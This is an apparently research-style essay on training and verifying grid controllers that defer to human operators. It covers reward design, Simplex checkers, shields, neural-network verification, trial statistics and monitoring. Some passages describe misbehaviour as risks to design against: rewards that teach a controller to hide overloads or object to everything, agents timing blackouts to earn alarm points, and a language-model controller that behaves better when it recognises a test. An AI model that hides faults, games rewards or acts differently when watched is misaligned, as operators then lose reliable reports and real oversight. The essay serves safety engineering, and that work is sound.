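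A simulator also solves the data problem in learning to defer. It can replay an hour from the same starting point, once for each possible response to a command, and score how bad each outcome is. Those scores can go directly into Mozannar and Sontag's loss function. This may be safer than reinforcement learning over a whole shift, because a program trained only to minimise the harm from its response to the present command isn't rewarded for steering the grid towards conditions in which operators don't interfere. However, this training wouldn't account for the way false objections wear down an operator's attention, so engineers would need to add a penalty for each objection.

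The results will depend on how realistic the simulated operators are. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that was likely to step in when recent progress fell below a set level. It ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people did. A simulated supervisor built on the common assumption that people react to single bad moves matched less well. The test was small, and they had tuned their supervisor on data from real people. Still, it suggests that a company with the wrong model of its operators could pick the wrong training method. The simulated operators' error rates and response times would have to come from drills with real operators.

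### Rewards that teach the wrong lesson

A controller in this simulator needs to be rewarded both for what happens to the grid and for how the controller treats the operator. Suppose an operator gives 100 commands, of which 5 are mistakes that cause an overload if carried out. The operator withdraws every mistake the controller contests and confirms every sound command. The selective controller in the table contests 4 of the mistakes and 6 sound commands.

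| Reward | Obeys everything, reports overloads | Obeys everything, hides overloads | Objects to everything | Objects selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 for each objection the operator rejects | **0** | **0** | −950 | −60 |
| +10 for each mistake caught | 0 | 0 | **+50** | +40 |
| −10 for each objection or reported overload | −50 | **0** | −1,000 | −110 |
| −2 for each objection, −100 for each overload, and −100 more if unreported | −500 | −1,000 | −200 | **−120** |

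In each row, training would push a controller towards the behaviour with the highest figure, shown in bold. The first reward teaches complete obedience, although it looks like a sensible way to reduce false alarms. The second teaches the controller to object to everything. The third, which a company might choose because it wants a quiet control room, teaches the controller to hide trouble.

Only the last reward favours the selective controller, and it works only if the simulator counts the overloads itself instead of relying on the controller's reports. The size of the penalty for objecting also matters. If it were 1 point instead of 2, objecting to everything would score −100 and beat the selective controller's −110. If it were above 40 points, obeying everything and reporting the overloads would score highest. In practice the minimum penalty is lower than these scores suggest, because an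 operator who faced 100 objections would soon stop reading them.

A bonus for catching the operator's mistakes is even riskier if the controller also switches equipment itself. It could then get the bonus more often by keeping the grid close to its limits, where the operator's commands are more likely to cause a violation.

The 2021 grid contest, which limited alarms with an attention budget, created a similar incentive. A blackout at the right time after an alarm could earn as many alarm points as surviving the week. Suppose an agent had raised an alarm half an hour earlier and had an even chance of surviving or of failing later without a valid alarm. Carrying on would earn it an average of (100 − 200)/2 = −50 alarm points, while causing a blackout at the right time could earn 100, although surviving would also improve its operating score. Marot and colleagues reported no deliberate failures,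 but this is only mildly reassuring because the two best agents relied largely on hand-written alarm rules and so had little opportunity to learn this strategy in training.

### What grid projects have trained so far

The European project AI4REALNET has done the most visible work on what it calls co-learning, in which people and AI adapt to each other. The CORDIS summary of the project to September 2025 lists three methods. Adjustable autonomy changes how much the AI does by itself. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a person's goals from their choices. In the third, a person guides a program that searches for good ways to divide airspace into sectors. In slides presented in February, AI4REALNET (2026) lists co-learning agents and an alarm function as parts of its software.

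These methods could help a controller learn what operators prefer, which is part of judging whether a command is a mistake. But the summary gives no results from trials with operators and describes no controller that learned how to respond to a command. In a 2025 study also listed by CORDIS, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues examined users' experience with an AI tool for grid congestion, but that tool supports decisions and doesn't receive commands.

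Newer grid agents run the grid better than earlier ones, but they are no better at responding to operators. On a simulated grid with 36 substations, Dogoulis and Cordy's agent earned about 95 per cent of the reward of a program that simulated every possible action one step ahead, and it decided roughly 200 times as fast. Its inputs include the state of the grid and limits on switching, but no operator commands. None of these 2025 and 2026 projects reports training a controller to respond to an operator's commands, so the evidence for trained deference still comes from other fields.

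### Controllers built on language models

A company might build a grid controller on a language model so that operators could talk to it, though most grid controllers are not language models. Developers could train it with written examples of good and bad responses to commands, but it might learn to handle little beyond the kinds of disputes in those examples. A model trained on a thousand disputed breaker orders might handle the next breaker order well but still accept a dangerous change to a battery's settings.

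Other learned controllers can have the same weakness. Teegavarapu and colleagues say that robot policies trained offline on large datasets are brittle and often struggle in conditions unlike their training data.

If the controller is a language model, developers could add disputes from railways and chemical plants to its training examples, and explain in each example why yielding or objecting was right. Either change might help the model handle kinds of command it hasn't seen, but a company would have to test that before relying on it.

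## How could the deference policy be verified?

Before relying on a trained controller, a company needs to know that the controller carries out legitimate commands, that it objects when it should, and that the operator and controller together do better than either would alone. A controller that obeys everything carries out every legitimate command but never objects. One that objects to every dangerous command prevents no accidents if operators confirm those commands by habit.

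Each of these claims needs different evidence. To test obedience, engineers can use tens of thousands of ordinary commands from the company's logs. Dangerous commands are rare, so engineers have to invent some to test objections. To test the partnership, they need simulator runs with operators alone, the controller alone, and the two together. Suppose operators alone clear 80 per cent of simulated overloads, the controller alone clears 90 per cent, and the two together clear 86 per cent. Without the controller-only runs, the trial would look like a success, even though the operators were making the controller's results worse.

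### Checking each action before it takes effect

Engineers can limit the harm from a learned controller's actions without verifying the controller. This approach, called run-time assurance, uses a simpler program to check each action just before it takes effect. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first developed it to test new controllers on critical equipment and to update them while the equipment was running.

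In a Simplex design, the learned controller proposes an action and an independent checker predicts the result. If that result is acceptable, the action goes ahead. If not, a simple fallback controller that engineers have already verified takes over until it is safe to hand control back.

The checker has to intervene while the fallback can still prevent the damage. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer stop in time. On a grid, suppose a line rated at 500 MW can carry up to 650 MW for five minutes, and the fallback can reduce its flow by 20 MW a minute. If losing another line pushed the flow to 600 MW, the fallback could bring it back to 500 MW in five minutes, but from 620 MW it would need six, which is too long. The checker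 should therefore reject any action after which the next loss would push the flow above 600 MW, even if nothing is overloaded yet.

The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is a strong case for a fallback with one narrow job, but because the pilot was unconscious, it doesn't show how a fallback should treat an operator who disagrees with it. On a grid, the checker can apply strict rules to the learned controller's proposals, because rejecting one doesn't override an operator. For an operator's commands, it should enforce only the short list of approved limits.

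Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built a Simplex system around a neural network trained to control a microgrid, a small local grid with its own generation. Their method automatically works out when the fallback must take over, using a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that marks a boundary the fallback provably never lets the system cross. In a real-time power simulator, the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network. The method is for systems that change continuously, as voltage does, but opening a breaker changes the grid in one jump.

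Run-time assurance also makes retraining easier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the controller it supervises. A company that retrains its controller every month could therefore keep the same approved safety mechanism, though it would still have to test whether each new controller objects to the right commands.

A checker that tests only the controller's actions would miss a controller that silently fails to pass on an operator's command. The company could add a timer outside the controller that starts when a command arrives. If the controller has neither carried out the command nor shown an objection within the permitted time, the timer alerts the operator and lets them control the equipment directly. Obedience would then depend less on how the controller was trained.

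### Shields and approval gates

A shield also blocks unsafe actions, but it leaves the learned controller in charge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically from written safety rules. The shield can also work during training, and in most of the experiments it helped the agent learn. It needs at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, and on a grid a power flow simulator can provide one.

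Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in the Grid2Op simulator. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with no action if any line would exceed 98 per cent of its limit. After a forced line outage on a 14-bus grid, an ordinary agent survived an average of 50 out of 200 steps without the shield and 158 with it. The shield rejected about 24 actions per run. A two-level agent with a shield survived all 200 steps.

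These results are weak evidence for shielding a real grid. Malik's paper is an early draft, and each figure comes from only 20 runs. On a larger grid, every version survived all 200 steps, even without a shield. The shield also failed to keep the ordinary agent within limits on the small grid, where the busiest line reached an average of 114 per cent. Doing nothing is a poor fallback when a line is already overloaded, and looking one step ahead can't reveal an overload that builds over an hour.

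An approval gate is simpler than a shield because it checks only whether a person has approved the action. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) tested one on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and without the gate every such request went ahead. The simulation granted approvals at random, so the experiment tested the gate's logic but not human judgement.

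Monitoring actions already under way was much less reliable. Qin and colleagues' system missed 38.7 per cent of the violations that arose during an action, and about three quarters of the cases in which a person came too close. These figures partly reflect the simulation's settings, because the researchers chose how likely the monitor was to notice a violation in each environment. The system never rejected a legitimate request, which the researchers attribute to the unusually clear line between allowed and forbidden actions in their simulation. A grid company should expect a few mistaken rejections and test for them separately.

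### What engineers have proved about neural networks

Formal verification aims to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated range, whereas tests check only a sample of inputs. Most of the networks in this work are made of neurons that add up weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Suppose a neuron calculates 2*x* − 1.5, where *x* is demand as a fraction of its maximum and lies between 0.6 and 1. The total lies between −0.3 and 0.5, so the output lies between 0 and 0.5. A verifier calculates ranges like this layer by layer. If the final range is within the limits, the proof is complete.

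The calculated range is often too wide. If two neurons always have the same value as each other, somewhere between 0 and 1, subtracting one from the other always gives 0, but their ranges alone would allow anything from −1 to 1. Verifiers narrow the range by tracking how neurons vary together and by checking separately the cases where a neuron is on or off. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini note in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

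Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believe was the first such method for power systems. They applied it to networks that classify a grid's state as safe or unsafe, on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. It could find ranges of inputs that all get the same classification, and states where a small change alters the classification. Verifiers have since become much faster. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023), a verifier took 18 seconds to solve a problem on a 300-bus grid that a conventional solver couldn't finish in an hour.

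*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) covers grids of up to 793 buses. Its networks estimate the cheapest safe way to run the generators for a given demand. For the networks that predict every voltage on the grid, the table shows the largest violation of the permitted voltage range, as a percentage of normal voltage.

| Grid | Neurons in each of three layers | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proven upper limit |
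|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 0% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 100 | 2% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 150 | 8% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 250 | 5% | 35% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns, because tests can miss it and a proof can overstate it. A violation of 35 per cent would be disastrous, so the proven limits are still too loose for a control room. Giraud and colleagues had trained these networks to keep the worst case small, which tightened the limits greatly. Without that training, the proven limit on the largest grid was 53 times normal voltage. On the 57-bus grid, they also proved that the trained network would not overload a line at any demand in the range they covered.

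None of these networks receives commands from an operator. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains that controllers are harder to verify than networks that produce a single output, because each action changes the situation the controller faces next. Engineers therefore have to verify the controller and its surroundings together over time.

Engineers could reasonably start by verifying small properties of a deference policy's individual responses. They could try to prove that marking an order urgent never makes the controller hold it longer, or that a larger calculated overload never makes the controller silently comply with an order it would object to at a smaller overload. If the part that chooses between yielding, contesting and escalating had only a few hundred neurons, it would be about the size of the networks that Giraud and colleagues verified.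 Engineers would still have to think of each property and write it as a formula, and nobody knows how to do that for "objects when it should".

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the inputs it covers. Giraud and colleagues covered demand between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal level, so their results don't apply when demand reaches 105 per cent. Their networks also take only demand as input, so a proof for the complete grid doesn't cover the same grid with a line out of service.

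The grid model may be wrong as well. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) explains that American grid companies traditionally use one model for real-time operation and another for planning. Different people maintain the two models, and only the real-time one includes individual breakers. An analysis of the 2011 blackout in Arizona and Southern California found that the two could give conflicting results. A company might therefore prove that its controller respects limits calculated with the planning model, then run it on a real-time model where those limits no longer apply.

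Wrong measurements have a similar effect. If a meter is stuck at 400 MW while the line carries 550 MW, a verified controller will do what its specification requires for 400 MW. A proof about the software also can't establish whether an operator will read the controller's objection or has information the controller lacks.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends adding a Simplex design at run time, because neither testing nor proof can guarantee that a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance guarantees also fail when the real system differs significantly from the model. If the checker and the controller share a faulty grid model, both will approve the same dangerous command. The checker should therefore have its own copy of the equipment ratings and, where possible,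 its own measurements.

### How many trials are enough?

Where proof isn't possible, a company can estimate a failure rate from trials. Suppose a controller fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

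After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 100. To bring the bound below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those 30,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the company would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to get it back below 1 in 10,000.

Testing obedience on this many commands is feasible, because a control room that handles 100,000 commands a year produces 30,000 in under four months. But if only 100 of those 100,000 are dangerous, as in the earlier base-rate example, collecting 30,000 dangerous commands would take 300 years. A company can accept a weaker result for dangerous commands, because a controller that catches most mistakes is already useful. Catching all of about 60 planted mistakes would show that the controller misses fewer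 than 5 per cent of mistakes of that kind.

The formula requires independent trials, and simulated trials rarely are. Engineers might create 30,000 runs by taking 30 recorded weeks and varying each one 1,000 times. If the controller handles one version of a quiet week in March, it will probably handle the other 999. A standard correction for grouped data is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

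where *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* at 1,000 and ρ at only 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 300 independent ones, so the bound is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. If there are no failures at all, the results can't reveal what ρ is, and the engineers have to assume a value.

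Trials also have to resemble the situations the controller will face. Cassiadoro and colleagues say that developers lack realistic data on grids under stress, because recorded data come mostly from normal operation. Suppose 1 per cent of real commands are given during storms and the controller fails on half of those commands, but the simulator includes no storms. The controller could complete 30,000 simulated trials without a failure and still fail on 1 real command in 200.

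Testers can deliberately look for hard cases. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, started a 14-bus grid with one to five of its 20 lines out, raised the load by 25 per cent, and had a simulated opponent disconnect more lines. There are only 21,699 combinations of starting outages, so a computer can try them all. The 186-line grid from the 2022 contest has about 1.8 billion combinations of five lines, so testers would have to choose which to try. The 14-bus grid did far better with Peter and Korkali's agent than without it, but the agent scored slightly higher with five lines out than with one. A result like that is a reason to check the simulation before trusting the agent. Tests on hard cases can reveal weaknesses, but they don't measure how often the controller would fail in ordinary use.

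Repeated attempts at the test weaken the evidence further. A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 commands has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the company retrains it after each failed attempt without improving it, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40 per cent. The company should therefore record every attempt and keep a set of test cases that the developers never see.

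### A test sequence

Testing should start where mistakes do no harm, and the controller should gain authority only gradually. CISA and its partner agencies recommend a similar progression for AI in industrial equipment. The stages and limits below are a proposal, and a company should set its own limits before the first test.

| Stage | What to measure | When to stop and fix the controller |
|---|---|---|
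| Replay of past incidents | Whether it objects in time, using only data available at that moment | It misses a danger that the N-1 calculation reveals |
| Deliberately wrong commands | Planted mistakes caught, and similar sound commands held | It misses more than 5% of the mistakes |
| False data | Whether it reports conflicting data or hands back control | It acts on a reading that other meters contradict |
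| Simulator sessions with licensed operators | Overloads cleared, mistakes confirmed, sound commands withdrawn | Operators do worse with it than without it |
| Shadow running without control | False objections per day, and commands lost or altered | It loses or alters any command, or averages more than three false objections a day |
| Limited authority | Delays, overrides and handovers | It delays a stop order or acts outside its area |
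| Retesting after each update | Commands that the old and new versions treat differently | Engineers can't explain a change |

To replay the European disturbance of 2006, testers would start before the first switching order at 21:38 and use the relay settings E.ON Netz actually had. The controller might have learned about a famous accident in training, so testers should also move the same problem to another part of the grid. They should include ordinary evenings too, because a controller that objects to everything would pass every accident replay.

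Each deliberately wrong command in the tests should be paired with a sound one that looks almost the same. In one run, the operator mistakenly orders the wrong line opened. In another, the operator orders the same line opened because there is a fire beneath it, and marks the order urgent. Comparing the runs shows whether the controller responds to the reason for an order or only to how unusual it is. The tests should also include false data, including a stuck meter, a line that the model wrongly shows in service, and a command from a source the system can't verify.

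Simulator sessions will probably be the slowest stage. A company would need about 600 independent incidents with the controller and 600 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in overloads cleared from 80 to 86 per cent. At six incidents per session, that is 200 sessions, and the real number would be higher because incidents handled by the same operator aren't independent. A smaller trial could still detect a large effect, such as operators confirming nearly every planted mistake. The sessions should also include wrong objections, sudden loss of the controller and use of the stop switch.

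During shadow running, the controller receives live measurements and copies of real commands but has no connection to the equipment. A test program can automatically confirm each command the controller objects to, so that engineers can check that the controller then releases it. This stage shows how often the controller would interrupt operators on a real shift, but not how they would react, because they don't see its objections.

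A company might then give the controller authority over one battery or substation, with the independent checker in place and an engineer present. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, a new tool typically takes many years to go from its first control-room tests to use by operators. A company could shorten the wait by running several stages at once at different sites, but it shouldn't skip the sessions with operators, because only those sessions test how people respond before the controller gets limited authority.

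After an update, a computer can rerun the first three stages overnight. Engineers can then replay several months of logged commands through the old and new versions and compare the responses. If 40 out of 30,000 differ, they can review each one, but if 4,000 differ, the company should treat the update as a new controller and repeat the whole sequence. A change to the equipment ratings or the operator's screen also calls for retesting, even if the controller's software stays the same.

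### Controllers that recognise a test

All of these statistics depend on a controller behaving the same way in a test as in service. That is a reasonable assumption for a small neural network that sees only measurements, but less so for a controller built on a language model. A language model may recognise signs of a test, such as an accident it has read about or measurements that are too tidy, and respond more carefully than it would on a real shift. A good test result would then overstate how well the controller behaves in service.

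Engineers can't count on the model's written reasoning to reveal this, because that reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its response.

Shadow running helps here because the company can give the controller the same inputs whether or not it is connected to the equipment. During the limited-authority stage, engineers could switch the connection on and off at random and compare the controller's responses. If the controller can't detect whether it is connected, it can't behave better only when the connection is off. Engineers would have to hide the difference, since a controller could detect that its actions never affect the next measurement. They could do this by using only decisions that an operator must approve in both conditions, so that a lack of effect looks like an ordinary rejection.

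Neither tests nor written reasoning can establish how a language-model controller will behave, so the independent checker should be able to block the controller's actions as well as monitor them. The only route from the controller to the equipment should run through the checker, so that an action it doesn't approve can't reach a breaker.

### Monitoring in service

Testing continues after the controller goes into service, because the grid and the people who run it change. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend using statistical methods to flag unusual outputs and regularly reviewing the results with operators and vendors. The company can track how many objections the controller raises for each type of command, how often operators confirm in response, and how quickly.

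Suppose the controller raises an average of three objections a day, at random times. A day with nine or more should happen by chance only once or twice a year, so nine would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The cause could be a storm, a failed meter or an outdated rating. A day with no objections should happen by chance about once every three weeks, but the chance of none in a given three-day period is about 1 in 8,000. After three such days in a row, the staff should check that the controller is still receiving data. In Ohio in 2003, operators worked for about an hour without knowing that their alarms had stopped.

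A fall in objections can also mean that operators are giving better commands, and a rise in confirmations can mean that they have stopped reading the objections. To tell these explanations apart, engineers can run the full N-1 calculation in the background on every command, including those the controller let through, and give each operator a few planted mistakes in the simulator every year. If an operator who caught most of the mistakes last year now confirms most of them, the controller's objections are no longer protecting the grid on that operator's shifts, even if the software hasn't changed. The company should then reduce false objections before it asks the operator to be more careful.
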